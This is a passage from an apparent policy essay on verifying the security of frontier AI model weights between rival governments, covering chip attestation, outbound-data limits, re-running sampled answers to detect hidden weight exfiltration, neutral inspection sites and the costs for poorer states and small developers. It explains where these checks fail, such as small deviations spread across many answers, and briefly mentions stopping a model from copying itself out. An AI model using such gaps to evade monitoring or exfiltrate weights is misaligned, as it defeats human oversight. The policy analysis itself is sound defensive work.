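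Short messages need an extra step. If Norland committed itself to "yes" or "no", Estmark could hash both words and see which one matched. Norland would therefore add a long random number to the message before hashing it, and reveal the number later.

A matching hash proves only that two files are identical. It doesn't show how many other copies exist or who has them, and a compressed copy of the weights would have a different hash.

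### Chips that report their own software

Attestation lets a chip prove to a distant computer which software it is running:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip and vouches for the public key that goes with it.
2. When the chip starts, it hashes the software it is about to run.
3. Estmark's computer sends the chip a new random number, so that an old answer won't work.
4. The chip signs the hash and the number with its secret key.
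5. Estmark's computer checks the signature and compares the hash with a list of approved software.

The approved software could keep the weights encrypted whenever they were outside a chip and release the decryption key only to other chips that passed the same check. Baker and colleagues suggest that this kind of containment might let a verifier account for all of a frontier model's uses and confirm where it can run. That would be a fairly direct check on weight security.

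Some leading AI chips already combine attestation with secure enclaves, which is called confidential computing, but it is hard to trust against a state. Harack, Trager and colleagues write in *Verification for International AI Governance* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, July 2025) that NVIDIA didn't design the version on its H100 generation to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing technologies.

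Software updates usually can't fix hardware flaws. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion, assuming $30,000 each.

China would also have to trust a key that an American manufacturer had put in the chip, and the United States would have the same problem with Huawei's chips. Opening a few chips wouldn't remove the need for trust, since according to Harack and colleagues, nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

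### Seals and sensors

A tamper-evident enclosure makes it hard to hide that someone has opened a machine, though it doesn't prevent the opening. Harack and colleagues would combine such enclosures with cameras, acoustic detectors and motion sensors. Most of these reveal nothing about the computations inside, so a laboratory could accept them without giving up secrets. But very detailed power readings can reveal some of the data a chip is processing, so the operator could share averages instead.

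Repairs make enclosures less convenient. AI chips often fail, and replacing one means opening its enclosure, probably with an inspector present. If 5% of a cluster's 10,000 chips failed each year, inspectors would have to attend more than one repair a day on average. A small cluster reserved for the most dangerous model would be much easier to keep sealed than all of a company's chips.

### How fast a file can leave

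A limit on outgoing data is one of the simplest measures to check, because it can depend on a slow piece of hardware rather than complicated software. A one-terabyte file takes about 2.2 hours to send at one gigabit per second, but about 93 days at one megabit per second.

A lower rate limit also means that fewer customers can be served. The table assumes that each customer receives 2,000 words a day, at about six bytes a word, with steady demand. Real services often send each token in its own package, which adds about 200 bytes per token, according to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026). The last column includes that packaging.

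| Limit on outgoing data | Time for 1 TB to leave | Customers served in plain text | Customers served with packaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 900 million | 20 million |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 90 million | 2 million |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 900,000 | 20,000 |

A company could therefore serve many more people under the same limit by changing how it packages the text. Even so, one megabit per second suits a model with few approved users better than a popular chatbot.

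If Norland can show that the limit works and covers every cable, it can promise that no more than 10.8 gigabytes, about 1% of the file, can leave in a day at one megabit per second. An intruder who got in yesterday can't yet have sent out the whole model, so the company still has time to find him if it is looking for intruders.

A limit on how fast data can leave a company's sites has to be based on the smallest useful version of the model. At one megabit per second, sending out one terabyte of weights would take about 93 days, but if the company could store the weights in a quarter of the space, it would take about 23. The limit also has to cover all sites together, because ten sites with a limit of one megabit per second each could send out one terabyte in about nine days.

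Even a perfect limit on data leaving through the cables would not stop an engineer from carrying the weights out on a storage drive. It also does not cover copies that left before it took effect, backups in another building, or weights on a cloud provider's machines.

### Re-running a sample of answers

A limit on outgoing data can't protect a popular model by itself. In the example of a service for 100 million people, the answers come to about 1.2 terabytes a day even in plain text. A limit loose enough for those answers would let a one-terabyte weight file out in less than a day. The company also needs a way to tell whether its outgoing traffic consists of answers.

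A model chooses each token partly at random, but the random numbers come from a starting value called a seed. If the company records the question, the settings and the seed, a second machine with the same model can work out which tokens the first machine should have chosen. The second machine would then find differences if someone had replaced the answer with pieces of the weights or changed its wording to carry a hidden message.

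Even machines that run a model correctly occasionally produce different outputs, because chips round numbers in slightly different ways. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) therefore estimate how likely each token would be if the model had run correctly. They tested their method on four open-weight models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights. For a 30-billion-weight model, they report that it cut the information an intruder could hide to less than 0.5%, with a false alarm rate of 1% or lower. In their example of a one-terabyte model with about a terabyte of daily traffic, the time needed to steal the weights rises from about one day to more than 200 days.

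Checking an answer also takes less time than writing it, because the second machine already has the finished text and can process many tokens at once. Rinberg and colleagues say this is typically three to ten times faster than generating them one by one. Zero-knowledge proofs can prove that a computation was correct without revealing the data, but they took hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for models the size of LLaMA 2, an open-weight model from 2023.

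The second machine doesn't have to check everything. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if one record in a thousand is false, checking 3,200 randomly chosen records gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. In the large service, an intruder who used one answer in a thousand to carry weights could send out about 1.2 gigabytes a day. Checking 3,200 answers a day would probably catch the intruder on the first day, after about 0.1% of the weight file had been sent out.

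Small deviations spread across many answers are harder to catch because they can look like ordinary rounding. The estimate of 200 days mostly reflects this problem. Checking more answers helps only until the remaining differences are too small to distinguish from ordinary errors, so making the arithmetic more consistent may help more than checking a larger sample.

In the current market, a thief who needed 200 days to copy a closed model's weights might be able to download a comparable open-weight model by the time he finished, because open-weight models recently trailed closed ones by roughly four to seven months. Under a halt on training, the same weights could remain valuable for decades, so a 200-day delay would be far too short. Someone would have to investigate small anomalies before the thief could finish copying the weights.

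The test models were also much smaller than a one-terabyte model, and larger systems may produce more rounding differences. The method assumes that the model isn't involved in the theft. It also covers only the machines that answer customers, so preventing theft by an engineer with direct access to the weight store requires a different control.

### A data centre both sides can inspect

Re-running answers raises an awkward question about who does it. If Norland's company checks itself, Estmark has no reason to believe the result. If Estmark does it, the company has to hand over its weights. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both governments inspect and monitor. In a typical check:

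1. Inspectors from both sides examine Norland's data centre and the neutral one, and sensors then monitor the hardware for changes.
2. Equipment in Norland's data centre sends Estmark hashes of the data it processes, while Norland keeps the data.
3. When Estmark wants to check a particular hash, Norland sends the data behind it to the neutral site in encrypted form.
4. Computers at the neutral site confirm that the data matches the hash and run tests whose code both governments have been able to examine.
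5. Both governments receive the result, and the site deletes the data.

Some test questions could stay secret so that companies couldn't prepare for them. Both governments would control who and what entered the site, and each might keep the power to wipe the site's memory in an emergency. The site might be in a third country. This is a much smaller undertaking than joint ownership of a frontier model, because the site needs a model only during the check.

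But the neutral site must have the weights to re-run Norland's answers, so a check meant to show that the weights haven't leaked creates another copy that thieves could steal.

For weight security, bringing the checking machines to the weights would usually make more sense. Baker and colleagues think chips at the data centre could do the checking if both governments had vetted the design and scanned the devices, though they expect this to be harder than vetting simple sensors. For chips kept elsewhere, they describe small "trusted clusters" that the two governments would secure together. Estmark would supply the chips, protect them from tampering and operate them. Norland would control the room around them, block wireless signals, search people on their way out and limit the data that leaves. If the governments could set up a similar room inside Norland's laboratory, Estmark could trust the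 calculation and Norland could keep the weights in the building.

The neutral site would still be useful for disputes that the governments couldn't settle at the laboratory. Harack and colleagues thought construction could start immediately, but said the site's security problems had no publicly known robust solutions. They judged that governments couldn't yet verify rules on data centre computing in 2025, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Those rules are broader than a duty to protect weights, though checking them would need much of the same equipment.

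### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues looked for ways to combine technical and human checks so that a weakness in one wouldn't make the whole system fail. They identified six largely independent kinds of evidence. The paper doesn't cover general laboratory cybersecurity, so the middle column below applies these six kinds of evidence to weights.

| Layer | What it could show about weights | Readiness and cost |
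|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Only approved chips can decrypt them | On sale in some form, but probably breakable; replacement could cost over $100 billion |
| Network taps | Outgoing traffic matches the declared work | Can fit existing chips; taps on every link would need redesigned hardware |
| Power and other sensors | Little directly, though a large undeclared use might show up | Methods unfinished; close coverage could take millions of sensors |
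| Whistleblowers | Staff know of stray copies or broken rules | Fairly cheap and nearly ready |
| Staff interviews | Staff accounts of access conflict | Fairly cheap and nearly ready |
| National intelligence | Someone has stolen or is selling the weights | Already in use, but hard for others to check |

The paper gives costs for particular pieces of equipment but no total for a working system. It says the technical layers could probably be evaded until researchers made substantial progress. An early agreement would therefore depend mostly on people while engineers tested the devices.

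The 18 interviews were meant to find mistakes and answer technical questions, and several made the authors more cautious about chips. One hardware security expert said researchers had broken every hardware security module they obtained. Another said it was very difficult to persuade chip companies to give up performance for security. Interviewees often favoured putting security functions in a dedicated part of the chip, which is simpler to protect.

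Other interviews were more encouraging. One interviewee with manufacturing experience said that many employees would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design, because it needs several approvals and physical tests. That would make a secret alteration harder to organise, but it would not reassure a government that thought the manufacturer's own government had ordered one. These are individual judgements, and 18 interviews can't establish how many experts would agree.

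### Equipment that could become a way in

In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) argues that new tools could make AI governance credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. But the tools would have to be close to those secrets. Cankaya and colleagues suggest, as one option, placing their gateway just inside the data centre, after other equipment has decrypted the incoming traffic. A malicious gateway there could read customers' conversations and perhaps help someone reach the machines behind it.

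Harack and colleagues accept that verification opens new routes for attack, but hope that two governments examining every connection will find weaknesses the company would have missed. Both effects are plausible, and which is larger depends on how secure the site was before. One more carefully inspected device may add little danger at an ordinary laboratory with many internet connections, but a permanent line to a rival government would seriously weaken security at an isolated SL5 site.

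The gateway design is meant to limit what each side has to trust. The gateway hashes traffic in both directions and sends the hashes to Estmark. A passive splitter, a piece of glass with no processor, divides the light in the outgoing fibre so that Norland receives an identical copy. Norland can recalculate the hashes and confirm that Estmark received nothing else. The gateway also evens out the timing of messages, because timing can carry information.

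Some network messages contain arbitrary numbers, which someone could use to hide information. The gateway replaces these with random numbers that neither government must be able to choose alone. A coin-flip protocol uses a hash to let them choose jointly. Suppose the two sides need a digit from 0 to 9. Norland picks 7 and sends a hash of it, combined with a long random number. Estmark then announces 5. Norland reveals its 7 and the long number, and Estmark checks that they match the hash. They add 7 and 5 and keep the last digit, 2. Neither side knew the other's digit when it chose its own, so neither could steer the result.

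*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) takes a similar approach to re-running work. Each government supplies a machine that it trusts, both machines repeat the calculation, and the governments compare the results under controlled conditions. The governments don't need to find a chip they both trust, but they do need to agree on the room where the machines run, since Estmark's machine would be handling Norland's data.

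Simple devices are easier to examine than AI chips. Harack and colleagues note that verification equipment often doesn't need the most advanced manufacturing, so governments could produce it together in older factories. Like Bucknall and colleagues, they propose developing the tools in public and paying outsiders who find flaws. According to one of Baker's interviewees, a hardware security laboratory did about 90% of its test attacks on open-source systems because they were easier to study.

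Publishing a gateway's design doesn't prove that the installed device follows it. Norland could ask Estmark for ten identical gateways, choose one at random to install and take the other nine apart. If Estmark had altered one of the ten, Norland would have a 90% chance of dismantling it. If Estmark had altered all ten, every gateway Norland dismantled would be an altered one. This check works only if examiners can recognise an alteration, which is another reason to keep the device simple.

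A check can be designed to release very little information. Harack and colleagues suggest that when automatic tests are inconclusive, human assessors could send out one bit for each judgement, perhaps by raising a flag visible from outside. At one bit a second, sending a one-terabyte file would take about 250,000 years. A single bit can still reveal something important, such as whether a site has a particular weakness, so the two governments would have to agree on the questions as well as the size of the answers. The assessors would also remember what they had seen, so in extreme cases they might have to live in isolation for years.

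An isolated site could avoid a permanent connection. Norland might store the hashes on site and give them to Estmark on a disk once a week, after checking that the disk contained nothing else. Estmark would learn of a problem several days late, but that delay may be acceptable for a model kept offline.

Every version still requires some trust. Cankaya and colleagues assume that somebody is physically monitoring the data centre, so that no traffic can avoid the gateway. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a forum version of Cankaya's working paper, leaves secret data centres outside its scope. A government that kept an extra copy of its weights in an undeclared building could pass every test at the declared one. The devices can show a good deal about a copy whose location is known, but only people and intelligence work are likely to find undeclared copies.

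### What exists in 2026

| Technology | Status |
|---|---|
| Hashing and digital signatures | In everyday use |
| Confidential computing | On sale; the UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined |
| Re-running answers to look for hidden weights | Research software, tested on models of up to 30 billion weights |
| Taps and re-running on one rack of H200 chips | Pilot under development at Amodo |
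| The gateway by Cankaya and colleagues | Detailed design |
| Checking machines supplied by both governments | Working draft |
| Neutral data centre | Proposal |

The pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes privacy software, tested confidential safety evaluations. It is evidence that two parties can test a model without sharing all their data, but it didn't test whether a hostile state could steal the weights.

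Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is combining network taps with a method for re-checking answers closely related to Rinberg's. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* also lists work on hashing network traffic, designing taps, analysing power use and wiping memory. This is the firm's own description, and it doesn't establish how well the system works. A single rack is also far smaller than a data centre with 100,000 chips, though it could be large enough to run a model worth stealing.

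Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration gateway to cost roughly as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a small amount for parts. Operating one would cost more. The company would have to keep the data behind the hashes for as long as the agreement requires, in case the other government asks to check it. For the service with 100 million customers, the answers and their packaging would come to about 53 terabytes a day, or more than 19,000 a year. The company would have to protect this archive of private conversations as well as the weights.

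Harack and colleagues thought that equipment outside the chips might take only several months of focused work to design, build and deploy, while new features inside chips would take several years. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, likewise sees an advantage in taps that engineers can add to existing data centres. The time estimates cover only the devices, and negotiating who may inspect them could easily take longer.

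In 2025, Baker and colleagues listed research funding among the field's open challenges. It is unclear whether "Pacing the Frontier", a letter published in July 2026, has led to new funding or projects.

A small trial could test several of these ideas together. A laboratory could put an open-weight model on one sealed rack, limit its outgoing data, re-run a sample of its answers, and offer outside teams a prize for removing the weights. Since anyone can already download the model, the laboratory would lose only the prize money if a team succeeded. American and Chinese engineers could both examine the equipment afterwards without revealing how their own countries protect important models.

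## Who pays, and what poorer states and smaller developers would owe

Defending a laboratory costs much more than the inspectors, sealed racks and network taps used to check its defences. There appears to be no full public estimate of what the higher security levels would cost. A government that hosts one licensed model, or a company with 40 employees, might have to stop the same thieves as a developer with thousands of staff.

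### What protection costs

Anthropic has published one of the few figures on the resources that security requires. In the 2025 policy that defined ASL-3, its standard for stopping criminals but not states that specifically target the company, it expected 5–10% of employees to work on security or closely related tasks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls the estimate vague. For a company with 2,000 employees who each cost $400,000 a year, that share would cost $40–80 million a year, excluding equipment.

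Stopping states from stealing weights would cost more. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues calls for buildings that meet the US government's rules for secret work, shielded racks, and AI chips with protections that manufacturers don't yet fully offer. Because a company can't add these quickly, the group behind the draft wants laboratories to prepare years ahead, so they can switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* says reaching SL5 could take five years of research and development.

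RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic about sites that only run finished models, and says engineers could build them today with proven technology. Such a site would have few outside connections, fixed software and tightly restricted access. Those limits might suit an emergency service, but not a company that updates its product every week.

Sites need guards and operators around the clock, and keeping one post staffed takes about five people after allowing for leave and illness. Suppose a site needs ten such posts, including two at the weight store because the SL5 draft doesn't let anyone work there alone. It would need 50 employees, who would cost $3 million a year at $60,000 each.

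The number of posts hardly depends on how many chips are in the building. That $3 million is 15% of the price of a $20 million data centre, but only 0.1% of that of a $3 billion one. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts the cost of a cluster of 100,000 chips at $3–5 billion. A uniform rule would therefore burden the smallest sites most, relative to their price.

For a large developer, lost research time may cost more than guards. Under the SL5 draft, engineers must test and sign all code before it runs beside the weights. If this took half an hour a day from each of 500 researchers, the company would lose the work of about 31 full-time researchers, or $31 million a year if each costs $1 million. The draft's limits on moving data might also prevent the company from spreading one training run over several sites.

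Monitoring also uses computing power. In August 2026, OpenAI expected a new system to monitor its models to use about 20% of the computing power that ran them. Such monitoring is relevant to SL5, which requires stopping a model from copying itself out, even though it doesn't secure the stored weights directly.

Delay can be the largest cost. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that a one-year delay, whatever its cause, would cost a typical 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life. At that rate, a six-month delay to rebuild for a new security standard would cost about $250 million. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* finds that including security from the start is simpler and cheaper, so governments could save developers a lot of money by announcing the standard early.

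Developers also earn less from a model that is released late. Willison (2026) quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who says that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasts 20 weeks, a two-week delay for a security review uses up a tenth of it.

### What a state without frontier models would owe

According to figures that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI and produced all 50 of the top-ranked models. Most other governments have no frontier weights to guard. A treaty might still require them to make it a crime to hold or sell stolen weights, help trace a thief who rents computers on their territory, and pass on warnings. They would need lawyers, police and a contact point for this work, but not a building secured to SL5.

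A state takes on the expensive duty when it hosts a frontier model, even if a foreign company owns the weights. More states may soon be in this position. IAPS expects energy shortages and slow permits to push many AI data centres outside the West, and thinks they will be especially vulnerable to attack there.

### A licensed model in a national data centre

Suppose Talvia, an invented middle-income country, wants to use a Norland company's frontier model in its hospitals and to check its power grid software for faults. It can use the model over the internet, or license a copy and run it in a national data centre.

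Remote access is cheap, and the weights stay in Norland. But Norland can cut off that access. In June 2026, a United States licence order led Anthropic to disable two models for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order treated using a model over the internet as an export. The Commerce Department had taken the opposite view of online software in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014.

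Customers who used the models through large cloud platforms also lost access. The Commerce Department withdrew the order on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, 2026), but the episode had already damaged trust. France's president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that somebody might switch off overnight.

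Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a government would have to spend tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars on enough computers to run models for its own sensitive work. If Talvia ran a licensed frontier model on those computers, it would also have to pay for strong security. If someone stole its copy of the model, other governments would ask whether Talvia had taken reasonable care.

Hosting the model might not make Talvia independent either. *AI Security Priorities* describes hardware that would itself protect weights in places where present safeguards aren't good enough. Talvia could then run the model without letting its staff read the weights, which would greatly reduce the danger from insiders. But if Norland's company could revoke the keys, Norland could order it to do so. If Talvia held the keys, a corrupt official might be able to extract the weights.

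The company could issue two-year keys that it can't cancel early. That would give Talvia time to plan, but Norland would have to accept that a hostile new government there could keep using the model until the keys expired.

Governments can also prepare for a cut-off with an open-weight model. Woodward and Rogoyski advise keeping lawfully obtained weights, and the computers to run them, rather than counting on downloading a model later. Much defensive work, such as sorting security alerts and deciding which repairs to make first, doesn't need the best model.

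Suppose remote access costs Talvia $10 million a year, an open-weight backup adds $5 million, and hosting the licensed model costs $25 million, including security. Each year there is a one-in-five chance that Norland cuts off remote access, and the backup would prevent four fifths of the resulting damage. The table shows the average yearly cost, including damage from cut-offs, and assumes that the locally hosted model always works.

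| Damage from one cut-off | Remote access only | Remote access with backup | Licensed model hosted locally |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $14 million | $15.8 million | $25 million |
| $100 million | $30 million | $19 million | $25 million |
| $500 million | $110 million | $35 million | $25 million |

With these invented figures, local hosting is cheapest only if a cut-off would do more than $250 million of damage. The table leaves out the harm from a leak of the local copy, most of which would probably fall on other countries. Talvia might therefore choose to host the model even when its neighbours would much rather it didn't, and might spend too little on guarding it.

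The company that owns the model is better placed to prevent this. A treaty could forbid the company to send weights abroad until the receiving site had passed a security test, and require it to pay part of the cost from its licence fees. Dividing the work would also make sense, because the company knows how to secure the machines, but only Talvia's government can police the site and prosecute a thief.

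Existing deals show how unequal the bargaining can be. The United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China in return for a large AI campus. Kenya is using its geothermal energy to attract a data centre but still relies on foreign platforms and hardware. A host like Kenya shouldn't be solely responsible for equipment it doesn't control.

### A developer with 40 employees

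A company with 40 employees would need two to four security staff to match Anthropic's figure of 5–10% of employees. But keeping two people at the weight store day and night would take ten staff, a quarter of the workforce. The company could avoid this by training smaller models, renting a secure site or publishing its weights.

The company could stay below the treaty's compute threshold and still improve its models, because algorithms keep getting more efficient. But governments might lower the threshold for the same reason. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) describes how, as an ability becomes cheaper to reproduce, more people have a reason to acquire it, and demand increasingly exceeds what governments will tolerate. The company's next model could need expensive protection even though its training runs are no larger than before.

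Renting a secure site would spread the fixed costs over many customers. However, the site's owner may also be a competitor, since Google and Microsoft both rent out computers and develop models. If the owner is foreign, its government may cut off the customer's access. The kind of site RAND describes would suit a finished model better than research, because the site's software can't change often.

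Publishing the weights may be the cheapest choice. Suppose the company could earn $4 million a year by selling access to its model, but guarding the weights to the treaty's standard would cost $5 million a year. Without the treaty, it would keep the weights private behind modest defences, with perhaps a 10% chance of theft in a year. Under the treaty, it would lose $1 million a year by keeping them private, so it would publish them, and the chance that a criminal gets the model would rise from 10% to 100%.

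Requiring safety tests before publication would prevent this, but a company whose model failed would have weights it could neither publish nor afford to guard. Anthropic's 2025 policy covers a similar problem. If the company couldn't meet its own security standard, it might move the weights to a dedicated, isolated network, and it would delete them if no such measure worked.

A small company could likewise take its model offline while it looked for a buyer or a secure host, but deleting the model might bankrupt it. In the example, a subsidy of just over $1 million a year would make guarding the weights profitable. Governments would have to limit such payments to models that companies trained before they could have known about the danger. Otherwise someone might train a dangerous model to collect the money.

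### Objections from poorer states, China and small companies

China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) says all countries should have "equal rights to develop and use AI" and opposes "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI". A coalition that refused models or chips to states with weak security could easily look like such a group.

*Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that in 2023 China and the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries at the United Nations, demanded that talks on digital rules ensure "full and equal participation of all States, especially developing countries". The MIRI draft falls well short of this, since the United States and China would initially be the only members of its Executive Council.

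The Ethiopian-born scholar Abeba Birhane wrote in 2020 of the "algorithmic colonization" of Africa, arguing that imported Western AI holds back local products and makes the continent dependent on foreign software and infrastructure. Remote access to a well-guarded American model would do little to address either problem.

Another, older complaint concerns security rules that let some states keep what others are forbidden to have. After India's 1998 nuclear tests, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to its prime minister, attacked the existing order as "nuclear apartheid".

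None of these critics was writing about weight security, and a duty to secure model weights is much milder than a ban on owning them. The objection becomes serious when security costs so much that only rich states and companies can afford to have the weights.

Small companies object as well. In July 2026 the Little Tech Association, writing for 179 founders and companies, asked the US government to base safeguards on a model's abilities, users and deployment rather than on whether it is published. The association was defending access to open-weight models, but the fixed costs of security also support its wider fear of rules that protect the largest companies. Even if a rule isn't meant to favor them, a $5 million bill that is trivial for a leading developer could close a smaller rival.

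Supporters of weight security can reply that leaks harm poorer states too, perhaps more than rich ones. In 2022 a ransomware campaign led Costa Rica to declare a national emergency. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that a state could lose access to the best models for defending itself while its attackers use models nearly as good. China's 2023 initiative calls for cooperation against the misuse of AI by terrorists and organised criminals.

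That is a good reason for Costa Rica to want Norland to guard its weights, but not for Costa Rica to pay for the security. Some governments might welcome a leak, because it would give them a model they couldn't otherwise afford. Their attackers would get it too. A hospital might take months to put the model to use, while a criminal gang could start the same day. A government with reliable, affordable access to the model would have less reason to hope for a leak.

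### Aid, lower standards and access

Security Council Resolution 1540 requires every state to secure dangerous materials, but it only invites governments to help states "lacking the legal and regulatory infrastructure, implementation experience and/or resources". A committee passes requests to possible donors but can't order anyone to pay. If an AI agreement copied this arrangement, Talvia could have to meet the full obligation while it waited for a donor.

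The IAEA set up its Nuclear Security Fund in 2002. The fund pays for most of the agency's work on nuclear security, including training and equipment for poorer members. It relies on voluntary contributions, and donors often specify how the agency must spend them. Such funding works for a training course, but a facility that stores model weights needs guards every night, including in years when donors lose interest.

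American aid to the former Soviet states began on a larger scale, with $400 million that Congress authorised in 1991. In 1994 the United States flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a poorly protected plant in Kazakhstan to Tennessee. It compensated Kazakhstan, which no longer had to guard the material. Talvia could similarly give up its local copy in return for money and guaranteed remote access, though nobody could prove that it had kept no other copy. Such aid can stop when relations collapse, as most of the joint work with Russia did in 2014.

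Poorer states might ask for a lower standard instead. The Seabed Disputes Chamber of an international tribunal considered a similar question in 2011, after the Pacific state of Nauru, which wanted to sponsor a deep-sea mining company, worried that it couldn't afford the liability. The chamber advised that sponsoring states generally have the same obligations whether they are rich or poor, because otherwise companies might register in states "of convenience" with weaker rules. But it accepted that the precautions a state must take can depend on its scientific and technical capacity.

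The same danger would arise with weights. If Talvia could host a frontier model at SL2 while Norland required SL4, companies would have a reason to move copies to Talvia, and thieves would target them there. Governments can more safely give poorer states extra time to pass laws, simpler reports and free inspections than lower security requirements. The level of protection should depend on the model, because a thief gets the same file wherever he steals it.

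Several poorer states could share one secure site. If six of them split the $3 million bill for guards and operators, each would pay $500,000. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that lenders might also charge less when several states share the risk of an AI project. But five of the six would depend on the government that controlled the site, so all six would need an agreement about cutting off access.

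The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer has a better way of raising money. Since 1991 richer members have paid into a fund on a fixed scale, and it covers the agreed extra costs of compliance for poorer members. An AI fund could likewise pay the difference between an ordinary data centre and a secure one. The protocol also gave poorer countries about ten extra years to phase out the chemicals. Hosts of frontier models couldn't have a similar delay, because a single leak might be permanent.

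Governments could also offer access to AI in return for compliance. In the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, AI chip sales to members carry a presumption of approval, while sales to non-members carry a presumption of denial. Scher and Thiergart describe a possible deal that would give China the previous generation of American models, or a share of the economic gains, for accepting an agreement that mostly restrains the United States. Providing those models over the internet would avoid creating more copies of the weights to guard.

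The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty rests on a similar exchange of restraint for access to peaceful technology. Its record is mixed. In 2008 the main nuclear suppliers allowed civilian nuclear trade with India, which had never joined the treaty, so a state outside the bargain got some of its benefits. AI suppliers would also be tempted to make an exception for a large customer.

Promises of access are also hard to trust. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that Europe built its own satellite navigation system even though it had been allied for decades with the United States, which could deny others the use of GPS. An agreement might reassure Talvia somewhat more if Norland could suspend access only for a serious security failure, after giving notice, and with the approval of a panel that Norland didn't control.

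The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues already charges the coalition's regular budget to the members of its Executive Council, initially the United States and China. This would pay for the coalition's own work, such as its technical body, but the article doesn't mention guards or buildings in Talvia. A small levy on developers could cover those. A 0.1% levy would raise $100 million for every $100 billion of yearly revenue, enough to give 20 secure sites $5 million each.
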